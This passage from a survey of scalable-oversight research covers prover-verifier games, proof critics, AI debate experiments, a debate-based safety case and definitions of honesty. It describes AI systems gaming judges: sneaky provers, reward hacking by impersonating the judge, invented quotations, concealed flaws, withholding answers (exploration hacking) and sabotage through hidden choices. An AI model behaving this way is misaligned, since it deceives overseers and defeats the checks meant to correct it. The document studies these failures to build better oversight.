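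### Models that prove answers to a fixed verifier

A designer can keep the soundness theorem by training only the prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then proves it to a verifier that a person has written and analysed. The verifier's soundness holds for every question and against every prover, including one that has read the verifier's code. The model's ability to prove its answers holds only on average, over the kind of questions it trained on.

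If the verifier accepts the model's answers with probability β on such questions, and its soundness error is *s*, the model is right with probability at least β − *s*. With β at 96% and *s* at 1%, it is right at least 95% of the time. On an unfamiliar kind of question, the model may fail to prove any of its answers, but the verifier still accepts each wrong answer with probability at most 1%. However, the share of accepted answers that are wrong can be much higher than 1%. If the model gets every question of some kind wrong, the few answers of that kind that the verifier accepts are all wrong.

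Greatest common divisors make a good test case because they have short proofs. The largest number that divides both 252 and 198 is 18. A prover can show this by supplying 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so it can't be larger than 18. The verifier only has to confirm the equation and check that 18 divides 252 and 198.

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the verifier accepted 96% of the model's answers when the training examples included annotations. A computer can find greatest common divisors quickly without help, so the experiment tests the training method on a task that doesn't need proofs.

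The training combines two methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations in which the verifier accepted. A doubly efficient protocol can generate these conversations because its honest prover is fast enough to run. For some harder problems, a designer can choose the solution first and build the problem from it. For example, some cryptographic systems need a large prime *p* and the factors of *p* − 1. Those factors are hard to find for a given *p*, so it is much easier to choose them first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime, as in 2 × 3 × 7 + 1 = 43.

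In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own attempts and learns only from those the verifier accepts. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would learn almost nothing, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with transcript learning. They prove that this works under simplifying assumptions that neural networks may not satisfy. Under these assumptions, halving the model's failure rate takes four times as many examples.

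They also regard the now common practice of training language models on automatically verifiable rewards as an implementation of their second method. However, if the verifier only compares the final answer with a known one, a model can earn the full reward with bad reasoning or a mistake that happens to produce the right answer.

### The price of a readable solution

Training a language model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI rewarded a model only for correct final answers to school mathematics problems. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

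Kirchner and colleagues then trained a prover to play two roles. It earned a reward for convincing a small verifier of correct solutions in the helpful role and of incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds and then trained the prover against it. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier in the main runs was about a thousandth the size of the prover.

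The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing false solutions, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, the only flaw was an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem. Human judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's, but that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues consider potentially flawed.

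By the end of training, the helpful prover produced far more correct solutions than the starting model, and people could check them just as easily. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suspect they overestimated it, because the same text had to serve as both working and explanation. Instead, one model could solve the problem and a second could turn its working into a readable proof.

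Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that other training settings would have worked.

How they combined the rewards also mattered. When the prover instead received a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't fit its role, however convincing, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed no longer rose steadily. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could distinguish them without checking the mathematics. This would be another tell of the kind Anil and colleagues warned about.

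Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers further by training new sneaky provers in three ways, for up to 8,000 steps. After the initial round, none fooled a verifier one hundredth the prover's size. A verifier one thousandth the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round. An attacker with more time or another method might still fool either verifier.

The soundness that Kirchner and colleagues aim for is therefore narrower than the classical kind. They define it only against provers from the same family of models, and they say their attacks are far from a complete test even of that. Verifiers in the layered protocol or sum-check can withstand a prover without having been tested against it. A trained verifier has been tried only against the provers used in its training and testing, and a reviewer may learn little from those results about how it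 would handle a new model that behaves differently. Kirchner and colleagues also needed a known right answer for every training problem, which a reviewer often doesn't have.

### A critic for the critic

A written mathematical proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, so a critic has to judge the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to verify proofs by listing their flaws and scoring them 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, they rewarded the verifier for matching human experts' scores, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and listing invented flaws.

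They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws the verifier reported were real and justified its score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were used both to train the verifier and to measure its improvement, some of the rise may have come from the verifier learning what this particular meta-verifier rates highly.

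The verifier's score then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs, the generator. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. So they also paid it for judging itself accurately. The reward is

0.76 × (verifier's score) + 0.24 × (1 − gap between the two scores) × (meta-verifier's rating).

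The table shows the reward when the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

If the verifier finds a fatal flaw, the generator earns 0.24 by reporting it and nothing by denying it. But if the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof a score of 1, a generator that has detected the flaw earns at most 0.76 by reporting it and can earn 1 by leaving it out. The formula therefore rewards the generator for predicting the verifier's verdict, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right.

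The formula doesn't reward the generator for expressing doubt either. Suppose the generator estimates a 60% chance that the verifier will give a score of 1 and a 40% chance of 0. Claiming 1 earns 60% of the full self-assessment reward on average, while the cautious score of 0.5 earns 50%. Under a proper scoring rule, the generator would maximize its expected reward by reporting the 60% chance.

As the generator improved, human experts needed longer to grade its proofs, so Shao and colleagues automated the grading. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a flaw. If enough analyses with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If the checks confirmed no flaw, the proof counted as correct. The remaining proofs went to experts or were discarded. Experts labelled no proofs in the last two rounds of training.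 Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, if the verifier always misses some kind of flaw, this procedure labels proofs with that flaw as correct and trains the next verifier on them.

For the hardest problems, the system revised its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it had made 16 rounds of revisions. Like repeated human judgements, repeated checks catch occasional oversights but not systematic errors. The risk of systematic errors is greater here because the same model wrote and checked the proofs.

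The strongest evidence for the method comes from human experts, who graded the best proofs for three contests. They found complete solutions to five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six in the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, the system scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. Every proof of a fully solved problem had passed all 64 checks, and when the system failed, it usually identified real flaws in its own proof. These results cover only 24 problems, and no prover in these tests was asked to write false proofs that would fool the verifier.

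### Checking a trained checker

A critic's accuracy can depend on who wrote the proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compares models' verdicts with those of a formal proof checker. OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 92% of proofs by Google's Gemini models but only 81% of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on its own proofs (91%) and on o3's (89%), so not every model is worse at checking its own proofs. A single accuracy figure for o3 would have hidden this gap, and it wouldn't have separated soundness errors from completeness errors.

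Like the fallible organiser of the conference, a critic that checks a proof many times is also more likely to reject a correct one. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), two open models became steadily less likely to reach a unanimous verdict as the number of checks rose from one to seven.

Researchers can sometimes prove that a trained checker is sound if it is small enough to analyse. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports such proofs for small trained components that answer yes-or-no questions by following chains of statements about people. All 23 training runs that learned the task produced a component that provably never outputs yes when the correct answer is no, however many statements there are. The proof-checking program Lean confirmed nine of these proofs.

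The same analysis rejected all five components that hadn't learned the task. One of them had passed all 3,000 random tests when there was no limit on its steps. In actual use, it had to answer after a fixed number of steps, and it failed on chains of four or more statements. The proofs start from the bits that a component receives from the language model, and only testing can show how reliably the model turns the text into those bits.

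## Tests of whether honest debaters win

Debate has theorems that trained verifiers lack, but these theorems hold only if the debaters play close to optimally. Experiments are needed to show whether a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, whether judges are accurate on the small claims they are given, and whether training finds the strategies the theorems describe. Most experiments address only one of these questions.

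### When the judge can't read the text

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge saw only what they quoted from it. The usual baseline was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments. Michael and others (2023) had people argue opposing sides, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and others (2024) found a similar advantage with language models as debaters, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Kenton and others (2024) tested mathematics, coding and logic, where the debaters were stronger than the judge but had no text hidden from it. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller there, and judges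 didn't consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

Part of debate's advantage over consultancy came from a weak baseline. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael recalls that the AI judge in one earlier study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half the sessions, such a judge is right only about half the time. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a better judge. They also trained a model to debate against itself. Debate was the only method in which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debaters improved.

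When the judge can't see the text, the honest debater can often win by quoting the sentence that settles the question. This supports economists' models in which rival speakers can show evidence. It only weakly supports the debate theorems, which concern judges who can see an argument but can't work through all of it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text.

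### When the judge sees the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues tested judges that could see both the problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model wrote a solution and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the judge received the defence but not the critic's response. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

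The judge's score is its macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how many points the critic added to this score.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
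| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where the critic helped, the improvement came mainly from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions.

A large gap in ability between debater and judge did not guarantee a benefit. The gap in problems solved is wider in the last row than in the first, yet only the first pair benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge had to check the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judge checked much less after a critic had spoken, and only summarised the disagreement. This explanation is still a hypothesis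 because it rests on only five pairs.

The experiment tests whether a judge can use a good objection, which is close to the premise about small claims. It doesn't test whether opposed payoffs produce good objections, because the critic was untrained, was free to agree with the proposer, and could win alongside it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

### Human judges with false beliefs

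In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates without hidden text for human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The experiments produced 507 human decisions.

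Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while under consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The improvement under debate was statistically significant, but the true effect is probably smaller. Both groups had a similar mix of true and false beliefs, so the debate group's lower starting accuracy may have been partly bad luck, in which case their second answers would tend to move back towards 50% anyway. After the debate, the judges were still less than eight percentage points more accurate than a coin toss.

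The judges' confidence helped predict their accuracy. Those who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of the sample. When Carro and colleagues combined judges into small groups, a majority vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a vote weighted by confidence. Letting the judges discuss the question did not improve accuracy. These results give some support to AISI's idea of giving confident answers more weight, though the weighting added less than three percentage points.

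Language models judging the same debates gained less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 already answered most questions correctly without debate, so they had less room to improve.

Neither set of judges provides a direct test of the theorems' premise, because both had to decide the whole question after reading both sides. In the recursive protocols, the judge rules only on the small claim at the end. A person who is right 58% of the time about the history of supersonic flight might still be very reliable at checking whether a document contains a particular sentence.

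### Conviction and truth

In most of these experiments, the designer assigns one debater the false answer, but that debater may believe the answer and so not be lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what models believed before they debated. They asked four models 300 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, five times each, and kept the 145 on which every model held its position when the wording changed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, then judged debates among the four.

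The models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Yet when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones that contradicted the model's beliefs higher, especially for clarity and relevance. When a model could choose its side, it tended to pick the one it expected the judge to favour, even if it believed the other side.

Carro and colleagues take the first finding as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The support is limited because these questions had no established right answers, and a model that believes something false would gain the same advantage. The judge may also have shared the debaters' beliefs, since language models learn from similar text.

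Their 2026 experiments give a reason to doubt this premise. They instructed some AI judges to hold a true belief and others a false one, then had them discuss each debate in groups of three. When all three were copies of one model, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In groups of different models, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. However, some judges may have kept a false answer because they were instructed to believe it.

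### Debaters trained against each other

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters to win, which none of the experiments with Elasky's or Carro's debaters did. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, who solves a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It could read the solution and the critique but not the debaters' private reasoning. It voted eight times on each solution, so if Alice won six of the votes, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25.

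Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. With Bob, her accuracy peaked only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, but it stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so debate's greater advantage is that training for too long does less harm.

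Bob didn't become honest, though. His reward depended only on getting the judge to reject Alice's solution, and he learned to attack correct solutions even when his instructions told him to confirm them. He won almost every debate by writing very long critiques until Kenton and colleagues limited their length. When the judge's reasoning was switched off, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Bob learned only slowly when his reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the truth, whether Alice was right or wrong.

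To test for convergence, the researchers let each version of Alice play against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both players improved at first, then seemed to stop after about 40% of training, with no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. This shows that they had stopped making easy gains against each other, but not that neither had a better strategy available, which an equilibrium requires.

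Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried a substitute for training that takes less compute in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model scored every pair of solution and critique. The group could then calculate what would happen if Alice submitted the best-scoring of ten solutions and Bob the most damaging of ten critiques.

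On programming problems, choosing the solution that the judge liked best made Alice less accurate. When Bob was added as a critic, the same method made her more accurate, but choosing his critiques more carefully did not detectably help. Letting Alice rebut the critique improved accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. On this evidence, the judge benefits from hearing an objection, and a contest between two optimised players adds little beyond that.

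In preliminary experiments, however, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible. Choosing among 50 solutions finds only tricks the model already uses, and a fixed critic may be able to handle those. During longer training, Alice can develop new tricks that a fixed critic hasn't learned to answer.

These protocols have a single level of argument, so they don't test what happens when Alice splits a claim into subclaims. Guan and Hou tested this with prover-estimator debate. Alice and Bob were separate copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters (three or eight billion in further runs), arguing about QuALITY passages. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 judged at the end of each debate. To get accurate probabilities from Bob, Guan and Hou penalised his errors by the Brier rule. They updated him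 at every training step and Alice at every fifth.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate he gave every subclaim a probability of about one half. Alice's behaviour barely changed, and her subclaims often had little to do with the claim she was supposed to defend. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, and reject the explanation that the models were merely too small. But the experiment can't separate these explanations, because the models were small, the argument trees were shallow and the judge's verdicts were noisy. The theorem also assumes that an honest Alice can split a claim properly, which the Alice in this experiment couldn't do. The result therefore shows that the training method failed, but not whether a more capable pair would reach the equilibrium.

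### A safety case that rests on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Marie Buhl and three co-authors published in May 2025, shows where such experiments would fit. It imagines an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in questions, the agent works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The argument that it won't do serious harm has four claims:

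1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by switching to any other strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use.
4. An agent that makes so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

For the first claim, developers would have to show that training has levelled off and that it hasn't stopped at a local equilibrium, where a debater can't gain from a small change of strategy but might from a larger one. Efficient methods exist for finding equilibria in games whose strategies fit in a table, but a language model's strategies don't. Training would also have to get close enough to an exact equilibrium. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, Alice's guaranteed reward for honesty was 1/4,096. If debaters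 could fall short of their best possible reward by more than that and still count as close enough, Alice might be dishonest at such an equilibrium.

A debate theorem could support only the second claim. That claim also depends on good human input, and Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors in that input, since random ones should average out over training. Humans are too slow to judge every training debate, so in the sketch an AI model simulates their judgements. Developers would then need evidence that this model copies human judgement faithfully and isn't helping the agent.

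The third claim relies on debating the agent's answers and actions throughout the agent's use and regularly retraining it on the results. The final paper gets a stricter check. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses it only if it passes every time.

The fourth claim holds only if sabotage takes many bad actions, because an average error rate doesn't limit how errors cluster. An agent could behave perfectly in 99 runs, take only bad actions in the hundredth, and still have a 1% error rate. Retraining during a run is meant to stop such a streak early, and resetting the data centre should make it harder to spread sabotage over several runs. If a single error could be disastrous, the third and fourth claims both fail.

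Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They call the lack of protection against exploration hacking a major gap.

### Answers that training never sees

Exploration hacking, in which a model withholds its best answers, can be hard to notice. Suppose Bob knows an objection that would win 90% of debates about a certain kind of code, but he doesn't want humans to learn about it, so he raises weaker objections and wins 30%. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that gets more reward than usual, but only if that behaviour occurs. If Bob uses the strong objection once in a million debates, there is about a 90% chance that it never appears in 100,000 training debates. His win rate levels off at 30%, and the developers may think he has learned all he can.

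No equilibrium theorem rules out Bob withholding the objection, because he isn't playing an equilibrium strategy. He would win more by raising it. The theorems describe how debaters behave when none of them can win more by changing strategy, but they don't show that training reaches that point. Making honesty a dominant strategy doesn't solve the problem, because a debater that cares more about avoiding changes to its goals than about winning will still hold back. Ordinary training can also miss a good strategy, but trying more varied answers usually helps in that case. A model that holds back on purpose may also resist trying them.

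Buhl and colleagues want exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that a debater isn't giving up large rewards. One idea is to stop training Alice but keep training Bob against her. If she had been holding back, a better Bob should be able to reduce her reward, so a steady reward would be evidence that she wasn't. The test fails if Bob is holding back too, which is a real risk when both are copies of one model. Another idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and check whether any earns more than the debater usually does. They expect developers will also need to examine the model's internal workings. In May 2025, they wrote that little was known about how serious a problem holding back is.

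Kenton and colleagues ran a related but much easier test. They instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and training still brought her close to her usual peak accuracy. But she was following a prompt rather than protecting a goal of her own, and she sometimes revealed the instruction in her solutions. A model determined to hold back would produce far fewer good answers for training to reward.

### What would support the theorems

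Experiments can show whether the theorems' premises all hold at once in real debates, though they can't refute the theorems themselves. A good test would use a protocol that a theorem covers, with several levels of subclaims and no text hidden from the judge. The experimenters would need to know the right answers and measure each premise separately. They could test the judge on the small claims alone, and train new opponents against each finished debater to look for weaknesses they can exploit. Evidence that the theorems are relevant would be strongest if honest debaters kept winning as both sides became more capable, even against opponents trained to defend false answers.

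Experimenters could test the protocol by Li and colleagues by counting how often Alice loses when her main answer is false. With a sensitivity limit of 4 and three levels, she should lose at least one run in 64 on average, or about 16 in 1,000. If she lost only two in 1,000, some premise almost certainly failed. The human might have answered the final questions wrongly, the agreed program might have accepted a bad way of splitting a claim, or Alice might have predicted Bob's random choices.

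The most damaging result would be if false answers won more often as training continued, even though the judge was right about the small claims and both debaters had the same training. Real debaters would then be moving away from the best play that the theorems assume. The theorems would also be of little use if honest debaters rarely had sturdy arguments for answers they knew to be right.

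## A correct answer and an honest account of the reasoning

Even if honest debaters always won and every verdict was correct, a reviewer wouldn't know how an agent had reached its answer, because the argument the agent offers may not be the one that led it to the answer.

### Found one way, proved another

Suppose a company asks an agent to choose a software library for its payment system. The library must be fast, have a suitable licence and pass a set of security tests, and twenty libraries meet these requirements. The agent picks one because it has a weakness that the tests don't cover, which the agent could exploit later. It then proves that the library meets each requirement. The proof is correct, so the agent passes any check of whether the library meets the requirements. A debate about which library is best might expose the weakness, but only if the opponent knew about it.

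A sound check establishes only that the argument supports the claim, and a cleverer check of the same claim wouldn't show how the agent chose the library. Another agent might pick the same library at random from the twenty and write the same proof. The reviewer would receive identical messages from both agents, so no test of the messages could tell them apart.

If several solutions are equally good by the stated criteria, an agent can choose among them to serve another aim. AISI calls this the exploitable search problem. One proposed remedy is to accept only solutions whose text has a particular hash, which would rule out most of them. But the agent could keep rewording its preferred solution until it had the required hash. If one text in a thousand has that hash, this takes about a thousand attempts. The company could instead ask for a list of all suitable libraries and draw one at random,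 but the agent might claim to have found only one.

### A tentative definition of honesty

AISI treats "provably correct" and "provably honest" as separate goals. It would like debate to return at least the model's genuine best guess on questions that the theorems on prover-estimator debate don't cover. It also hopes that if the theorems aimed for honesty instead of correctness, they would require less stability in the arguments and less computing power.

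Its initial guess at a definition is that no small circuit can tell the model's correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. The circuit here is a small program that can query the model at each step, like the one that plays Bob in prover-estimator debate.

The definition is based on the idea that if a model knows an answer is wrong, someone who can question it should be able to find out. Suppose a model works out the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and deliberately reverses 500 of them. A circuit could identify the 500 lies by asking each question again as part of another task, where the model has no reason to lie, and comparing the answers. The model therefore fails the definition. Now suppose that each question asks whether a large number is a quadratic residue, and that nobody has a fast way to tell. A model that guesses may also be wrong 500 times, but it passes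 because it doesn't know which guesses are wrong and no small circuit can identify them.

A circuit that could spot wrong answers to yes-or-no questions could also fix them by reversing the answer. A model that satisfies the definition therefore gives answers about as good as it could easily make them, which is close to what people usually mean by a best guess.

The definition still needs work, starting with the meaning of "better than chance". Suppose a model judges 100 short programs and 100 long ones, and gets 95 of the short ones and 60 of the long ones right. A circuit labels the model's answers about short programs "correct" and its answers about long programs "incorrect". The circuit therefore labels 61% of the correct answers "correct", but only 11% of the incorrect ones. If the definition compared these two rates, the model would count as dishonest merely because it is less accurate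 on long programs. If the definition instead counts how many labels are right, the circuit doesn't beat chance, because it gets 135 of the 200 labels right and labeling every answer "correct" would get 155 right.

Which strategies the circuit may query also matters. In the notation of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which AISI borrows, it may query any strategy in the class 𝒜, such as any neural network of a given size. A model then can't escape a penalty by telling the same lie in every setting if another network in the class would tell the truth. But the circuit also penalises innocent mistakes that another network of the same size could have spotted. If the circuit may query only the model itself, it no longer penalises such mistakes, but it may miss lies the model tells consistently.

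Some questions have answers that nobody can verify, such as whether a code change will still be easy to maintain in five years. Over many such questions, a model that met the definition could still make mistakes, but they wouldn't be ones it could easily have recognised. Nobody could test this directly without knowing which answers were correct, so someone would have to prove that a protocol leads to honesty in equilibrium. The definition doesn't apply to questions that have no correct answer even in principle, because there are no correct runs to tell from incorrect ones.

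The definition covers only answers, not the reasons for them. The agent that chose the library with a hidden weakness would satisfy the definition, because the library does meet the requirements.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

One way to make an explanation match a decision is to show the decision-maker only the explanation. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) use this idea in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. A classifier called Arthur sorts inputs into two classes but sees only a small part of each, such as a few pixels of an image. Merlin, a cooperative prover, sees the whole input and chooses which part to show Arthur to help him name the right class.

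Merlin and Arthur could still use a secret code. Suppose Arthur has to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and every picture includes both sea and sky. If Merlin always shows him a patch of sea for a boat and a patch of sky for an island, Arthur is right every time, even though a patch of sea isn't evidence of a boat.

An adversarial prover, Morgana, makes this code fail. Like Merlin, she shows Arthur part of the picture, but she tries to make him name the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which prover chose the part he sees, and he may answer "don't know". If Morgana shows him the sky from a picture of a boat, he says the picture shows an island. To avoid such mistakes, he has to stop relying on sea and sky, so Merlin has to show him something that appears in only one class, such as a mast.

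The completeness error ε_c is the share of inputs for which Merlin fails to get Arthur to name the right class. The soundness error ε_s is the share for which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. Each error is the larger of the values for the two classes, and researchers can measure both errors on test data.

The theorem uses these errors to bound the precision of Merlin's features. Precision is the probability that another input containing the feature Merlin showed belongs to the same class, averaged over inputs. If the two classes are equally common, a useless feature has a precision of 1/2 and a conclusive one has a precision of 1. The bound is

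precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / [1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/*B*].

Here *B* is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The relative success rate α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs that contain a feature Merlin could use to convince Arthur. Morgana doesn't have to play perfectly, but the bound weakens if she is much worse than Merlin at finding such features. The quantity κ measures what Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation.

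They explain κ with pictures of six different fish and six different fruits:

| Class | Six pictures | Seventh picture |
|---|---|---|
| A | One fish each, all different | All six fruits |
| B | One fruit each, all different | All six fish |

Each fish appears once in each class, so seeing a particular fish gives no information about the class. But Merlin can show a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur will be right about six pictures out of seven. Morgana can fool him only on the one remaining picture in each class, where the misleading features are crowded together. Here κ is 6, both errors are 1/7, and α and *B* are 1. The bound then guarantees a precision of at least 36%, consistent with the true figure of 50%. Without κ, the formula would have falsely guaranteed at least 71%.

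With a completeness error of 5%, a soundness error of 1%, and κ, α and *B* all equal to 1, the precision is at least 94%. The features then supply, on average, at least 0.67 of the one bit of information needed to identify the class. If κ is 10, the guaranteed precision falls to 85%. If κ is 100, it falls to 44%, a useless guarantee because even an uninformative feature has a precision of 50%.

The guarantee therefore relies on the assumption that κ isn't large and α isn't small. Nobody can currently confirm this about κ for a realistic dataset. κ can't exceed the number of possible features in one input, but if any set of pixels counts as a feature, this number doubles with every extra pixel. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to identify a set of features with a large κ even if one existed. When they treated κ and α as small constants in experiments on handwritten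 digits, the bound never exceeded the measured precision, which supports the assumption for one simple dataset. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the bound to problems with many classes by taking one class at a time.

Wäldchen and colleagues also tested whether the method could expose a hidden motive. Using census records, they trained the classifier to accept only men. Merlin could show Arthur one feature of each person, and received a penalty for showing the person's sex. When they trained without requiring soundness, he avoided the penalty by showing education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of feature revealed the sex. When they required a soundness of at least 90%, this code stopped working, and Merlin went back to showing the person's sex despite the same penalty. A larger penalty made him hide it, but accuracy then fell to 45%, which ended the discrimination.

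The researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. When they left these features in, Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex. Such features can be highly informative, so the guarantee can hold even when the real rule is "accept men". An auditor would have to notice what the features stand for and would need a Morgana about as powerful as the company's Merlin.

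The method explains Arthur's decisions, because he sees only what the provers show him, but not why Merlin chose a particular feature. A code-writing agent is in Merlin's position, since it sees the whole problem and decides what to show the reviewer.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Language models often write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they need it for some problems. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, passing information through a fixed number of layers for each one. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but only a limited number one after another.

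Suppose someone shuffles five cups by a long series of swaps and asks for the final order. The effect of each swap depends on the order the previous swaps left. A transformer that answers immediately has to track the whole series within a fixed number of layers. If it writes down the order after every swap, each step is easy.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

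| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that certain circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve |
| About log *n* | At most, problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| About *n* | The cups, and any other task that needs a fixed amount of memory and one pass through the input |
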